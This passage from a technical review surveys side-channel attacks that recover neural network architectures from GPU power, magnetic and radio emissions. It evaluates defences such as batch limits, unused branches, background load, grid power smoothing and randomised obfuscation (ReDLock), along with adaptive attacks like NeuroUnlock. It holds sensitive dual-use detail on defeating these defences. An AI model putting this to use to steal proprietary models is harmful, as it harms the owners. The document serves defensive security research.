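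Maia and colleagues pointed out that a faster sensor with less noise would work with a smaller batch. Horváth and colleagues' attack on the Jetson Nano supports this, since it identified the architecture from a single trace with a batch size of one and images only 32 pixels wide. Their probe took a billion readings a second, about 21,000 times as many as the three-dollar sensor. But a single image fills the Nano's small GPU much more easily than a desktop GPU. The team had also slowed the clock to 76 MHz, which made every operation last longer, and the attack only had to recognise known architectures. Rebuilding an unknown network from a single-image trace on a large GPU would be much harder.

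An attacker with a cheap sensor could also send the same image many times and average the traces. If the noise is random, averaging 64 runs reduces it by a factor of eight. The readings would fall at slightly different moments in each run, so a combined trace could show details that the sensor misses in any single run. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) averaged 500 recordings per input to study how weights leak by radio. The 2021 attack used only one query, so a defence that limits batch size would probably have to limit repeated queries too.

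How well small batches protect against a radio receiver is unknown. Xiao and colleagues tested ModelSpy, their radio attack, only on batches of 64 to 784. ModelSpy reduces the signal to 10,000 readings a second, fewer than the cable sensor takes, which would leave 66 readings for the 6.6-millisecond video frame. As built, it would presumably do badly. However, the receiver takes 8 million readings a second before this reduction, and an attacker could keep more of them by accepting more noise and computing.

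This defence makes busy services less efficient. In the video example, processing frames singly instead of in batches of 16 takes 3.3 times as much GPU time per frame. For language models, *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five, a reduction that a strict limit on batch size would prevent. The right batch size also varies considerably. In *A-GHOST* (2026), a system that streams data to a GPU for analysis, representative batches held 7,493 or 13,533 events, depending on numerical precision.

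An owner who already processes one input at a time, as a camera might, loses nothing by limiting batch size. A service that merges requests from several users into one batch has to limit the size of the merged batch, because otherwise an attacker can create a large batch by sending many single-image requests at once. Small batches can also help an attacker recover the weights. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) needed two days to collect and align their traces on a Jetson Orin Nano with a batch size of one, and five days with a batch size of 16.

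### Unfamiliar software

Because the 2021 attack relied on practice networks, Maia and colleagues suggested running the protected network on a framework with new kernels or an unusual order of operations, for which the attacker has no training data.

The same layer can leave different traces depending on how the GPU computes it. A GPU can compute a convolution as a large matrix multiplication or with a Fourier transform, which replaces the sliding of the filter with simpler multiplications. Xiao and colleagues show the trace of a 12-layer network in which the software had selected the Fourier method for layers 5 to 8 and matrix multiplication for the others. An attacker who had seen only one method could easily misread the trace left by the other.

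In an appendix, Maia and colleagues also explained how to defeat this kind of defence. Some frameworks have optimisers that merge operations or replace them with faster versions, which would cause errors in a classifier trained only on unoptimised networks. An attacker can avoid this by recording practice networks with the optimisers both on and off, and training the classifier on all the recordings.

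Xiao and colleagues ran a test of this kind with two public frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow. They trained ModelSpy on one framework or both and tested it on 100 unseen networks, using an RTX 3060 Ti. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Attack trained on | Layers, PyTorch | Layers, TensorFlow | Hyperparameters, PyTorch | Hyperparameters, TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 97.1 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
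| TensorFlow | 82.8 | 94.8 | 68.3 | 91.0 |
| Both | 97.5 | 95.0 | 93.6 | 91.5 |

The fall to 66.9% is in layer accuracy, the share of moments in the trace that the attack labels correctly. When Xiao and colleagues ran the 2021 method on their radio signals, it labelled 87.1% of moments correctly and still had an LER of 0.49. The sequence recovered at 66.9% would probably be worse, so the defence works fairly well against an attacker who has prepared for the wrong framework.

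Training the attack on both frameworks removed the protection. The attack then predicted PyTorch hyperparameters more accurately than after training on PyTorch alone, presumably because it had more data to learn from.

The extra preparation also requires little recording. For each GPU, ModelSpy trained mainly on 2,300 practice networks whose memory activity a profiler had recorded and labelled automatically. It needed radio recordings of only 260 more, with ten runs each. At the test recordings' average of 0.12 seconds per run, that is about five minutes of signal. Adding another framework would presumably take a similar amount of recording.

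Anyone can download PyTorch and TensorFlow. A company that writes its own kernels and keeps them private would be better protected, because an attacker could not run practice networks on them, though Xiao and colleagues did not test this. Private kernels would probably be slower than those chosen by NVIDIA's TensorRT, a program for running trained networks that times several versions of each layer and keeps the fastest.

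The protection would also last only as long as the software stayed secret, and if the framework leaked, its owner would have to write another one. Cryptographers try to avoid this by following Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except a key, which can be replaced in moments if it leaks. *NeuroPlug* (2024), a defence for chips built for neural networks, applies the principle to architectures.

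Operator fusion, which merges consecutive operations into one kernel, is a milder way to make software unfamiliar. It removes the notch between, for example, a convolution and its ReLU, but ModelSpy can treat the merged pair as another layer type. Xiao and colleagues report that fusion hardly reduced the attack's accuracy, apart from occasional mistakes on normalisations, but they give no figures. A prepared attacker will probably cope with a disguise that relies on changes in fusion, as *NeurObfuscator*'s partly does.

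ModelSpy performed worse on designs missing from its training data, such as filters with an even width. A network's owner could deliberately use such designs, but the attacker could then add them to the training data.

### Unused branches

An unused branch takes a copy of the data at some point in the network, performs an operation on it and discards the result. The network's answers stay the same because no later operation uses that result. Here is a small example:

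```
image → convolution A → ReLU → convolution B → ReLU → fully connected → answer
                         └→ pooling → discarded
```

The GPU runs the pooling between the first ReLU and convolution B, so an observer reads:

convolution, ReLU, pooling, convolution, ReLU, fully connected.

Every label is correct, and the sequence looks like an ordinary image classifier. The mistake comes from the 2021 attack's assumption that each operation works on the result of the one before it. A trace shows the order of the operations and how demanding they are, but not where each one gets its input. Even if every operation takes just one input, either the image or an earlier result, these six can be connected in 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 = 720 ways, only one of which is a straight chain.

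Maia and colleagues added convolutions, normalisations and poolings of this kind at regular points in a network. Their classifier easily labelled the added operations, but these still made its estimate of the layer structure wrong. They don't say how many operations they added, how large the error was or how much slower the network became.

In the example, the extra pooling is one deletion on a true sequence of five operations, for an LER of 0.2. It can also upset the hyperparameters. Suppose the image is 32 pixels wide throughout the real network and the unused pooling halves its copy to 16. The attacker estimates correctly that the pooling puts out an image 16 wide and that convolution B takes in one 32 wide. In a chain the two have to match. If the solver only had to reconcile these two numbers, it would pick the value $x$ that minimises

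$$(x-16)^2 + (x-32)^2$$

which is 24. Two correct measurements have produced a width that occurs nowhere in the network.

The branch's position also matters. The clean-up step in the 2021 attack removed any pooling that came before an activation function, so an unused pooling between convolution A and its ReLU would probably have disappeared from the recovered sequence. The step also merged neighbouring operations of the same type, so an unused convolution just before convolution B would have looked like part of it. This hides the addition but makes convolution B seem larger than it is.

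The delay is easy to predict. Since the GPU normally finishes one kernel before it starts the next, each added operation contributes its full running time. If the original network takes time $T$ and the additions take $t_1$ to $t_n$, the new total is

$$T' = T + \sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j$$

Maia and colleagues describe the delay as linear in the number, type and size of the added operations. If a network takes 10 milliseconds to run, adding ten pooling operations of 0.05 milliseconds each makes it 5% slower, and adding ten convolutions of 0.5 milliseconds each makes it 50% slower.

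This favours additions that take little compute, and so does the LER, which counts every edit equally. But such additions may do little harm to the attacker's copy. A normalisation leaves the size of the data unchanged, so it causes no conflict for the solver, and a surrogate with a few extra normalisations may train about as well as one without them. Errors in the sequence can matter, though. When Maia and colleagues randomly altered one to five steps of AlexNet, the resulting networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the number of changes grew. However, they did not train surrogates from networks protected by unused branches.

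Added operations that change the size of the data disrupt the attacker's reconstruction more, but they are also easier to detect. An attacker who suspects unused branches can leave out one operation at a time and check whether the remaining size estimates are consistent. In the example, leaving out the pooling makes them all consistent with a width of 32. With many added operations, there would be far more combinations to try, and noisy estimates would make the check less reliable. The owner can evade the check by adding operations whose input and output sizes match their neighbours, but the attacker then recovers a working network that is only slightly deeper than the original.

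Padding a network with extra work is an older idea. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed adding layers at random places to confuse an attacker who watches a processor's cache. An attacker who can see memory traffic can detect unused work more easily than one with a magnetic sensor, because data that the chip writes and never reads again points to it. A defender can make later operations read that data, but *NeuroPlug* argues that this doesn't help much, because real networks almost never show such a pattern, so an attacker would recognise it as fake.

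An attacker with only a sensor could also use knowledge of what normal networks look like. Maia and colleagues placed their additions at regular intervals, and a recurrent network trained on protected examples could probably learn to spot that pattern, though random placement would be harder to learn.

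## Keeping the GPU busy with other work, 2021 to 2026

The GPU runs an unused branch in sequence with the rest of the network, so each operation still leaves its own plateau in the trace. Maia and colleagues also tried to blur the plateaus by running unrelated work at the same time as the network. This background load requires no change to the network or its framework.

### Two programs on one GPU

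A program sends kernels to an NVIDIA GPU through queues called streams. The GPU runs the kernels of one stream in order, but it can run kernels from different streams at the same time if it has free processors. For example, a ReLU that occupies half the chip can run alongside a matrix multiplication from another stream, and the current in the power cable then reflects both.

A GPU normally runs separate programs in turn, giving each a short time slice. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets kernels from several programs run at the same time. A background load can therefore disturb a trace by interrupting the network with other work when the programs take turns, or by adding its own power draw to the network's when they run together.

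In the first test, Maia and colleagues used a stress-test program to keep the GPU fully loaded while the network processed a large batch. The program completely distorted the magnetic signal.

To find how much background load an owner needs, they trained the attack's classifier on clean traces from a GTX 1080, then recorded the same test networks repeatedly, raising the load each time until accuracy fell below 50%. Ordinary light use of the GPU did not affect recovery. Recovery got worse as the load neared 35% of the GPU's capacity, where the background's peaks were about as high as those of the protected network, which used 10 to 45% of the GPU when it ran alone. At a load of 45 to 50%, the background masked the network.

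In the main GTX 1080 test, convolutions made up about 51% of all samples, so an attacker could have scored about 51% by labelling every sample a convolution. If the load test had a similar mix of layers, the classifier's 50% accuracy at the end of that test means it was getting almost nothing useful from the trace.

But the classifier had never seen a trace with a background load in it, and an adaptive attacker would train on such traces.

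### Why a steady load would fail

Maia and colleagues compare the masking effect to jamming with a constant signal. However, a constant added to the trace would be easy to remove, and their own attack would presumably cancel it by normalising each trace before classification. The protection therefore has to come from something else.

Suppose a GPU has a power limit of 175 watts, and a network on it draws 20 watts in the gaps between kernels, 70 during a ReLU and 130 during a convolution. If the background load draws a steady amount, the total is roughly

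$$P_{\text{total}}(t) = \min\bigl(P_{\text{network}}(t) + P_{\text{background}},\; P_{\text{limit}}\bigr)$$

| Background load (watts) | Gap | ReLU | Convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 70 | 130 |
| 40 | 60 | 110 | 170 |
| 100 | 120 | 170 | 175 |
| 155 | 175 | 175 | 175 |

With 40 watts of background the pattern only moves up. With 100 watts the ReLU and the convolution become hard to tell apart, although the gaps remain visible, and with 155 watts the trace is flat. This effect, saturation, probably explains the stress test. In the third row, the network and the background together need 230 watts during a convolution but get only 175, so the GPU lowers its clock speed and both jobs take longer.

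Saturation fits the graded test less well, because the network's 10 to 45% and the background's 45 to 50% add up to 55 to 95%, which left the GPU with spare capacity on average. Contention is a more likely cause. When two jobs compete for processors and memory, each kernel takes longer by an amount that depends on what the other job is doing, and the attack relies on durations to estimate hyperparameters. The background's kernels also start and stop, which adds false notches. If the GPU was switching between the two programs by time slices, the trace would have contained stretches of background about as high as the network's plateaus, and a classifier trained on clean traces would have assigned labels to those too.

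This is an inference from the reported figures, and no experiment has separated the three effects. The differences between them matter to the owner because an attacker can undo some effects more easily than others. Averaging many runs of the same query removes irregular additions to the signal if the attacker can align the runs and the background work does not repeat in step with the queries. It does not restore differences in signal height that the power limit has cut off.

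One test used an irregular load against an attack that needs no external sensor. In *Deep Neural Exposure*, Arefin and Serwadda (2021) used a monitoring program to read an RTX 2060's built-in power sensors a hundred times a second. With up to 83% accuracy, they identified which of ten well-known architectures was running. To test the defence, in *Dissecting the Origins of the Power Side-Channel in Deep Neural Networks*, Arefin and Serwadda (2024) ran random matrix multiplications on an RTX 2060 Super while it classified images. The size of each matrix varied at random between 2 and an upper limit, which they raised in powers of two until the attack's classifier did about as well as guessing, or about 9% accuracy with 11 families of networks to choose from. Without the noise, the best classifier had reached 73%.

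This shows that an irregular load can defeat such an attack, but not that the load had to be irregular. The attack used summary figures for each trace, such as its sum and root mean square, which a constant load would also change. An attacker also needs much less detail to identify a network's family than to recover every layer.

Arefin and Serwadda's other countermeasure is to block nvidia-smi, the NVIDIA tool they used in 2024 to read the GPU's sensors. A cloud provider can block it in the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among customers. Arefin and Serwadda consider this less workable on a desktop, where the user controls the machine. Blocking the tool also would not stop anyone with a sensor on the cable.

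Background load also offers less protection when the attacker controls the machine. The attacker in the 2021 study is a customer who buys a protected program and runs it at home. Arefin and Serwadda made sure no graphics-intensive programs were running while they recorded, and noted that such a customer could easily do the same. A vendor would have to build the background load into the protected program, where the customer can't simply close it.

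### Aiming for level power

A defender could try to keep the GPU's power draw steady throughout a run instead of adding noise. Jeon, Karimian and Lehman (2021), in *A New Foe in GPUs*, showed that someone who shares a GPU with the victim can work out a few core parameters of a network by profiling power. They proposed a hardware scheduler in the GPU to keep power consistent. Their published abstract mentions defences only as "potential solutions" and gives no measurement of how steady the power became or how much slower the network ran. Owners could not add a hardware scheduler to an existing GPU.

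Software can only partly approximate the idea. Most operations in a network need the result of the one before, so a scheduler cannot move a light operation to a better time. It could process two batches slightly out of step, so that one batch's convolutions run at the same time as the other's ReLUs. But convolutions usually last much longer than ReLUs, so the two would rarely cancel out, and filler work would have to cover the rest.

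The closest thing to a worked-out design is *Maya* (Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2019), a controller for ordinary processors that steers a computer's power towards a target. It lowers power by slowing the clock or running an idle thread, and raises it with a "balloon" thread that does arithmetic in a tight loop. The program's power changes before the controller can respond to a measurement, so a controller that only filled the measured gap would keep missing the target, and the total power would retain much of its original shape. Maya's controller therefore also keeps a running summary of how the program has responded so far, and its designers tune it beforehand on a training set of programs.

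Even with that controller, Pothukuchi and colleagues advise against a constant target. A controller reacts only after power has drifted from the target, so each change in the program's activity produces a short burst before the controller corrects it. In a neural network, those bursts would occur at the boundaries between layers, where the original notches were, and would look similar from one run to the next.

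They prefer a target that keeps moving, so that the trace resembles that of some other program. A random level held for a random time is not enough, because repeated activity in the program can still show through, and a neural network with many identical blocks has plenty of that. Their choice is a sine wave plus random noise:

$$r(t) = c + A\sin(2\pi f t) + g(t)$$

Here $r$ is the target power, $c$ the offset, $A$ the height of the wave, $f$ its frequency and $g$ the noise. All of these change at random during the run, including the average and spread of the noise. The sine waves imitate loops in a program, and the noise covers abrupt changes.

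Pothukuchi and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker who knows the algorithm and trains against it, and they report that Maya was effective on two multicore machines. But they designed this version for attackers who read a machine's own power sensors, and they exclude attackers with oscilloscopes or antennas. The sensors are reliable only about every 20 milliseconds, and a GPU can run a whole network in that time. For faster measurements, they suggest a hardware controller that responds in about 10 nanoseconds, so this defence would again not work on existing machines.

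### Smoothing power for the electricity grid

Since 2025, cloud companies have worked hard to level GPU power, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Training a large model can occupy tens of thousands of GPUs, which compute in step and then pause together to exchange results. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds at such a pause. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) found that these power swings are strongest at about 0.2 to 3 cycles per second, close to frequencies at which power-station turbines and long transmission lines resonate.

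Several of the remedies are background loads of the kind Maia and colleagues tested. Choukse and colleagues, from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, built one called Firefly. It checks the GPU's activity every millisecond and starts matrix multiplications when activity drops below a set level. With MPS it slowed training by less than 5%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar system that sends tiny test kernels to the GPU in a low-priority stream and times them. If they come back quickly, the GPU is idle and the system adds filler work. If they come back slowly, it stops. (The same trick lets any process learn when its neighbour on the GPU is busy, and *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* uses the length of time slices in a related way to recover networks.)

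These systems are probably too slow to hide a network's layers. Oracle's takes about 5 milliseconds to react, and the three-dollar sensor of 2021 would take 235 readings in that time. Firefly checks once every millisecond, and the sensor would take 47 readings between checks. An attacker looks for dips in power that last a fraction of a millisecond, which are too short to affect the grid.

Meta's version may come closer. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a constantly running filler kernel for a cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs. It sends a continuous stream of instructions to the tensor cores, the GPU's units for matrix arithmetic, and times the instructions. When they slow down, the training job must be competing for the same processor, so the filler yields it. The filler can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU, and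 it slowed training by less than 3%.

Because this filler monitors its own instructions instead of waiting for a power reading, it might react within a single kernel. It would yield during a convolution and resume during a ReLU, which leaves the tensor cores free. This would produce, in software, something like the level power that Jeon and colleagues describe. Power could still briefly spike or dip at each switch, as Pothukuchi and colleagues expect with any constant target.

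The filler also works only on data in the processors' registers and does not use the cache or main memory. This leaves the memory free for the training job, but it is a weakness against a radio receiver. The far-field signal comes mostly from memory traffic, and the filler adds none, so the network's radio trace might look much as it did before. Xiao and colleagues instead propose running dummy inferences, which produce memory traffic.

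NVIDIA has built power smoothing into the GB200. The owner sets a minimum power level, and the GPU draws extra power whenever the workload alone would use less. Choukse and colleagues note that this minimum can be set no higher than 90% of the GPU's rated power, while brief peaks can reach at least 110%. The power trace can therefore still vary by a fifth of the rated power. An attacker could amplify the remaining variation if the sensor's noise is low enough.

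Other remedies work further from the chip. *EasyRider* smooths a whole rack's power draw at its power supply, over thirty seconds or more. The load on the grid then changes gradually, but the current between that supply and the GPU changes as sharply as before, and so does the field around it. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) treats software smoothing as only a supplement to other measures, so grid operators may not push for more of it.

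Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these systems makes a network harder to recover, though this would be fairly easy to do by repeating an existing attack with the smoothing on and off. Owners of inference services also can't count on getting the protection as a by-product. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) attributes the swings to training and reports that inference does not create similar patterns, so an owner who runs filler work during inference would be paying for it only for secrecy.

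### The cost for one GPU

Maia and colleagues say the main drawbacks of background load are higher power consumption and possible effects on the GPU's lifetime, but they give no figures. The grid projects allow a rough estimate.

If a GB200 serving a network averages 400 watts over the day and filler work holds it at 1,000 watts, the extra 600 watts come to 14.4 kilowatt-hours a day, or 5,256 a year. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that adds about $526 a year before cooling. The GPU's energy use rises by 150%, far more than the 10.5% that Choukse and colleagues calculated in a simulation with the floor at 90%. Their GPUs were training a model and already spent most of their time near full power, whereas a GPU that answers queries may sit idle for much of the day.

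The owner could save most of this energy by running the filler only while a query is in progress. But the filler would then start and stop with the inference and reveal its total running time, which was the one feature that let Horváth and colleagues tell three versions of DenseNet apart.

Ardestani and colleagues point out that data centres and GPUs cost far more than the electricity they use, and that the supply of power now limits how many GPUs a company can run. If all 83,000 GPUs in their cluster drew an extra 600 watts each, the filler would take about 50 of the site's 150 megawatts, power that could otherwise run more GPUs.

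The loss of computing capacity depends on how busy the GPU already is. Suppose the background load uses 50% of the GPU, as in the GTX 1080 test, and the two loads add up. A network that uses 30% fits alongside, with 20% to spare. A service that uses 90% would have only the remaining 50%, so it would have to turn away about 44% of its queries or move them to other GPUs. Filler that backs off when the main job needs the GPU, as Meta's does, avoids most of this loss and slows the main job by less than 3%. But it gives less protection than the 50% load, because it backs off when the network is working hardest and would leave the big convolutions almost unmasked.

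A slowdown of a few per cent would hardly matter to someone waiting for an answer, but reliability might matter more. Choukse and colleagues warn that under MPS a fault in the filler can crash the main job, because the two share one GPU context. They also warn that Firefly's constant monitoring took up many CPU cores.

There is little evidence on wear. The GB200's smoothing feature has a limited lifespan, and a built-in counter tracks how much remains. Choukse and colleagues call the expected lifespan reasonable compared with the usual five years for a GPU, while Oracle puts it at one to two years, depending on use. Both estimates are for NVIDIA's built-in feature, and neither Choukse and colleagues nor Oracle estimates how much faster an ordinary GPU ages when it runs dummy kernels.

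### When the owner needs the trace

Background load can also interfere with an owner's use of traces for security. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) checks that a GPU is running the right kernels by recording each kernel's activity under trusted conditions and comparing later runs with that reference. If four comparisons in a row fail, it flags the kernel as compromised. In one test, an attacker made a GPU skip or disable layers of a neural network, which ruins its predictions. ShadowScope detected this 95% of the time on average, with false alarms in 2% of normal runs.

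The alarm reads the GPU's performance counters, so a load that changed only the emissions would not affect it, but filler kernels change the counters too. Almusaddar and colleagues compared traces of AlexNet running alone and alongside other work, on a scale where 1 means identical. The score was 0.982 for AlexNet alone, 0.953 with further copies of AlexNet and 0.897 with a simple program that adds vectors. They warn that the last figure could mean more false alarms. The number is hard to estimate because the alarm uses a different measure of similarity.

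In the same figures, extra copies of the network disturbed the trace less than a simple, unrelated program did. If emissions behave like counters, which nobody has tested, running dummy inferences with a copy of the protected network might hide it less well than running a different kind of work.

ShadowScope's method could also help an attacker. To find where each kernel begins and ends, ShadowScope inserts a small marker kernel before and after it. The markers use an unusual type of memory operation that stands out in the counters, and they can also encode the input size. An attacker who can read the counters would get labelled boundaries between layers, and a sensor fast enough to detect such short kernels might also reveal those boundaries.

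## Attackers learn to reverse the changes, and random changes answer them, 2022

Researchers who proposed these defences had usually tested them against attacks trained on unprotected networks. In 2022 Mahya Morid Ahmadi and four colleagues, at TU Wien and New York University Abu Dhabi, built an adaptive attack, which trains on the defence itself. *NeuroUnlock* takes the wrong architecture recovered from a network disguised by *NeurObfuscator* and works back to the original. The same paper proposes a defence, ReDLock, which makes its changes at random so that such an attack has less to learn.

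### Why an optimised disguise is predictable

*NeurObfuscator*'s genetic search starts from random settings, so two runs on the same network may give different results. But every run optimises the same score within a latency limit, and Li and colleagues found that the search first uses the effective changes that add the least latency. The tool has so few changes to choose from that an attacker who runs it on a thousand networks will see the same few repeatedly.

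Many of these tricks leave marks that ordinary networks rarely have. Suppose the attacker recovers three convolutions in a row, with these channel counts:

64 to 64, 64 to 64, 128 to 128.

These layers can't form a simple chain, because the second puts out 64 channels and the third takes 128. But 64 + 64 = 128, so the first two are probably halves of a single layer that takes 64 channels and puts out 128. A person could write a rule for this case, but a model trained on enough examples can find that rule and others that nobody has noticed.

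### A translator for layer sequences

Ahmadi and colleagues treated the problem as translation from one language to another:

1. They generated 5,000 random networks for pictures 32 pixels wide, profiled them on an RTX 2080 Ti, and trained five recurrent networks to read layer sequences from the traces. None of these networks was disguised.
2. They disguised networks from a second random set of 2,000 and let the five predictors read the results. Each network now gave a pair: the sequence the predictors read and the true one.
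3. They wrote every layer as a short "word". For example, "conv2d 3 64 3 1 1" is a convolution with 3 input channels, 64 output channels, filters 3 wide, a stride of 1 and padding of 1. A whole network becomes a sentence.
4. They trained OpenNMT, an open-source translation program, to turn the first sentence of each pair into the second. One recurrent network reads the disguised sentence and another writes the original. At each step an attention mechanism gives the writing network a weighted average of what the reading network has stored, so that it can concentrate on the relevant layers.

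The first sentence in each pair contains the predictors' mistakes and the owner's changes, so the translator learns to correct both. Correcting the mistakes matters because misreadings of ordinary kernels may account for much of *NeurObfuscator*'s high LER.

The attacker must have system privileges on the GPU to read its performance counters, and someone with only a magnetic sensor or a radio receiver does not have those privileges. The translation step needs only a layer sequence, so it could in principle follow an emission attack like that of Maia and colleagues, but Ahmadi and colleagues did not try this.

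The attacker also needs the obfuscation tool. That is a fair assumption for *NeurObfuscator*, whose code is public.

The third assumption favours the attacker more. Ahmadi and colleagues put the accuracy of existing size estimates at around 98% and treated them as perfect. But the clue in the example above comes entirely from the sizes, which four of *NeurObfuscator*'s eight changes are designed to falsify. *NeuroUnlock* covers only branching, deepening and skipping. Disguising the sizes too would presumably make the original architecture harder to recover, though the paper does not measure how much harder.

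### What the translator recovered

The team tested the attack on 200 random networks for each defence and on four standard ones: VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32.

| | *NeurObfuscator* | ReDLock |
|---|---|---|
| LER on random networks, before translation | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| LER on random networks, after translation | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| LER on standard networks, before translation | 0.64 | 0.74 |
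| LER on standard networks, after translation | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Extra latency on standard networks | 37% | about 100% |

Translation cut the LER by an average of 52% on the standard networks disguised by *NeurObfuscator*. For a sequence of 20 layers, that is a drop from about 13 edits to about six. The cut was 68% on the random networks, probably because they came from the same generator as the training examples.

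The team then trained a surrogate of VGG-11 on the CIFAR-10 images, using the architecture that the translator recovered. Its accuracy came within 1.4 percentage points of what the true architecture reached under the same training. However, that accuracy was only about 70%, and VGG networks can exceed 90% on CIFAR-10, so the gap might grow or shrink with better training. The result also covers only one network.

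In transfer attacks, surrogates with VGG-11's true architecture fooled the original 98% of the time. Those with the architecture recovered from *NeurObfuscator*'s disguise succeeded 75% of the time, up from 0.3% before translation. For ReDLock, the figure after translation was 40%. But a publicly available ResNet-34, which an attacker can use without recording anything, reached 88%, so in this test the attacker would have done better to skip the side channel. Maia and colleagues had a similar result with VGG-16, where a ResNet surrogate beat one with the right architecture. *NeuroUnlock* therefore threatens owners who fear a copied design more than those who fear transfer attacks.

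### ReDLock

ReDLock uses the same three changes, branching, deepening and skipping, but chooses them at random instead of searching for the best combination. Each change has an independent 50% chance of being applied to each layer, so a layer has a 1 in 8 chance of staying as it is. ReDLock makes 20 versions of the network this way, runs the ordinary side-channel attack on each, and keeps the version with the highest LER.

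Randomness helps when a fake layer looks like a real one. A skipping layer with 128 input and 128 output channels, for example, could belong to a genuine ResNet. An attacker learns to delete this layer if the tool nearly always puts one after the third layer, but has to guess whether it is fake if the tool does so only half the time.

The translator cut ReDLock's LER by only 14% on the standard networks and 19% on the random ones. Ahmadi and colleagues describe ReDLock as 2.16 times more resilient than *NeurObfuscator*, but it is not clear how they calculated this. After translation, ReDLock's average LER was about 2.1 times *NeurObfuscator*'s on the standard networks (0.64 against 0.31) and 3 times on the random ones (0.60 against 0.20).

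An attacker who uses the translator against ReDLock gets an LER of about 0.6, roughly the same as an attacker without one gets against *NeurObfuscator*. The paper's description suggests, but doesn't explicitly state, that the translator's training set included networks disguised by ReDLock, which would make this a proper adaptive test.

ReDLock doubled latency on average, an increase of 100% against 37% for *NeurObfuscator*, which the paper calls "slightly higher". The doubling is about what one would expect from Li and colleagues' measurements on single layers, where branching added 21 to 49%, deepening 39 to 89% and skipping 70 to 130%. If ReDLock applies each to half the layers and the delays simply add up, the total is 65 to 134%. ReDLock does not take latency into account when it picks a version. A variant that did could presumably be faster, but choosing for speed would bring back some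 of the pattern that the randomness was meant to remove.

The number of possible combinations can also overstate how much an attacker has to guess. Three yes-or-no choices per layer give an 11-layer network $2^{33}$ combinations, or about 8.6 billion, but an attacker who can check the layers one at a time has at most 88 cases to consider, eight per layer. How far layers can be checked separately depends on how closely the fake ones resemble real ones. A modest translator, with two recurrent layers of 500 units on each side and fewer than 2,000 training networks, had little success with this, but a larger one with more examples might have more.

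### One disguise, or a new one for every run

ReDLock makes its random choices once, before the owner deploys the network, and every query then runs the same altered version. An observer who averages many runs can get a very clean trace, but only of the altered network, because averaging doesn't remove changes that are the same in every run.

The weakness is that the attacker only has to succeed once. *NeuroPlug* makes a related argument about memory traffic on chips built for neural networks. If a defence adds a fixed amount to what an observer measures, repeated runs converge on the true value plus a constant (22,400 in its example, the first layer of VGG-16), and anyone who learns the constant can subtract it. *NeuroPlug* reports breaking *NeurObfuscator* and other defences this way in at most 60,000 runs. The argument applies better to a constant built into a product than to ReDLock,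 whose choices differ between networks and work a little like a key. *NeuroPlug* also found that splitting and fusing layers in general enlarges the attacker's search only moderately.

An obvious response would be to randomise afresh for every run. For a secret that stays the same, this can backfire. Under ReDLock's rules, a given layer appears without any change in one run out of eight, so the chance that an observer has seen it bare at least once in $n$ independent runs is

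$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^n$$

The chance that a given layer has appeared unmodified at least once is 74% after 10 runs and 93% after 20. After 50 runs, there is a 99% chance that each of 11 layers has done so. The observer still has to align the recordings and identify the unmodified version of each stretch, which is probably the shortest. An owner who rotated through ReDLock's 20 versions, instead of discarding 19 of them, would face a similar risk.

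*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on systems that scramble a language model's weights before handing them to an untrusted GPU. These systems change the scrambling key every few rounds to stop an attacker from accumulating observations. The attack collects the differently scrambled copies, aligns them and combines them to remove part of the scrambling. It reads the weights from the GPU's memory, not from emissions, so the comparison is limited.

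Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, used the power consumption of a reprogrammable chip to recover the pictures a network was processing. As a defence, they replaced each pixel value with a similar one that has a different power signature, following a fixed, public rule. An attacker who retrained on pictures altered in the same way largely defeated this defence, and the substitution reduced the accuracy of the owner's network more than the attacker's. They conclude that a robust defence needs changes that are random or depend on the input. That advice makes sense for pictures, because each one may pass through the network only once, but the architecture is the same in every run, so an observer can keep measuring it.

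### Why random noise fails against trained attackers

Random noise is the simplest way to avoid a learnable pattern, and an early test shows how little a small amount of it achieves. The attack in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, which its creators later named DeepSniffer, relies on the duration and memory traffic of each kernel. They added random errors to the amounts of memory that the kernels read and wrote:

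| Size of the random errors | LER |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.16 |

Without noise, the LER was about 0.08. Even the largest errors left the attacker with only about 16 edits to make for every 100 layers. There is no mention of retraining the predictor on noisy traces, which would probably have reduced the errors.

The attack copes because it does not judge each kernel alone. When its creators tried that, about 30% of kernels came out wrong even without noise. Their predictor borrows from speech recognition, where a listener who mishears one word can often work it out from the rest of the sentence. Suppose noise distorts a normalisation so that its measurements favour pooling by 60 to 40. If nine out of ten kernels in that position are normalisations in real networks, the odds become

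$$(0.4 \times 0.9) : (0.6 \times 0.1) = 6 : 1$$

in favour of normalisation, and the predictor gets it right after all.

This also explains why obfuscation does so much better than noise at first. Noise causes errors in each kernel independently, so the predictor can use neighbouring kernels to help correct them. Branching or skipping changes several neighbouring kernels together, so the context misleads the predictor too. But those changes follow rules that the translator can learn.

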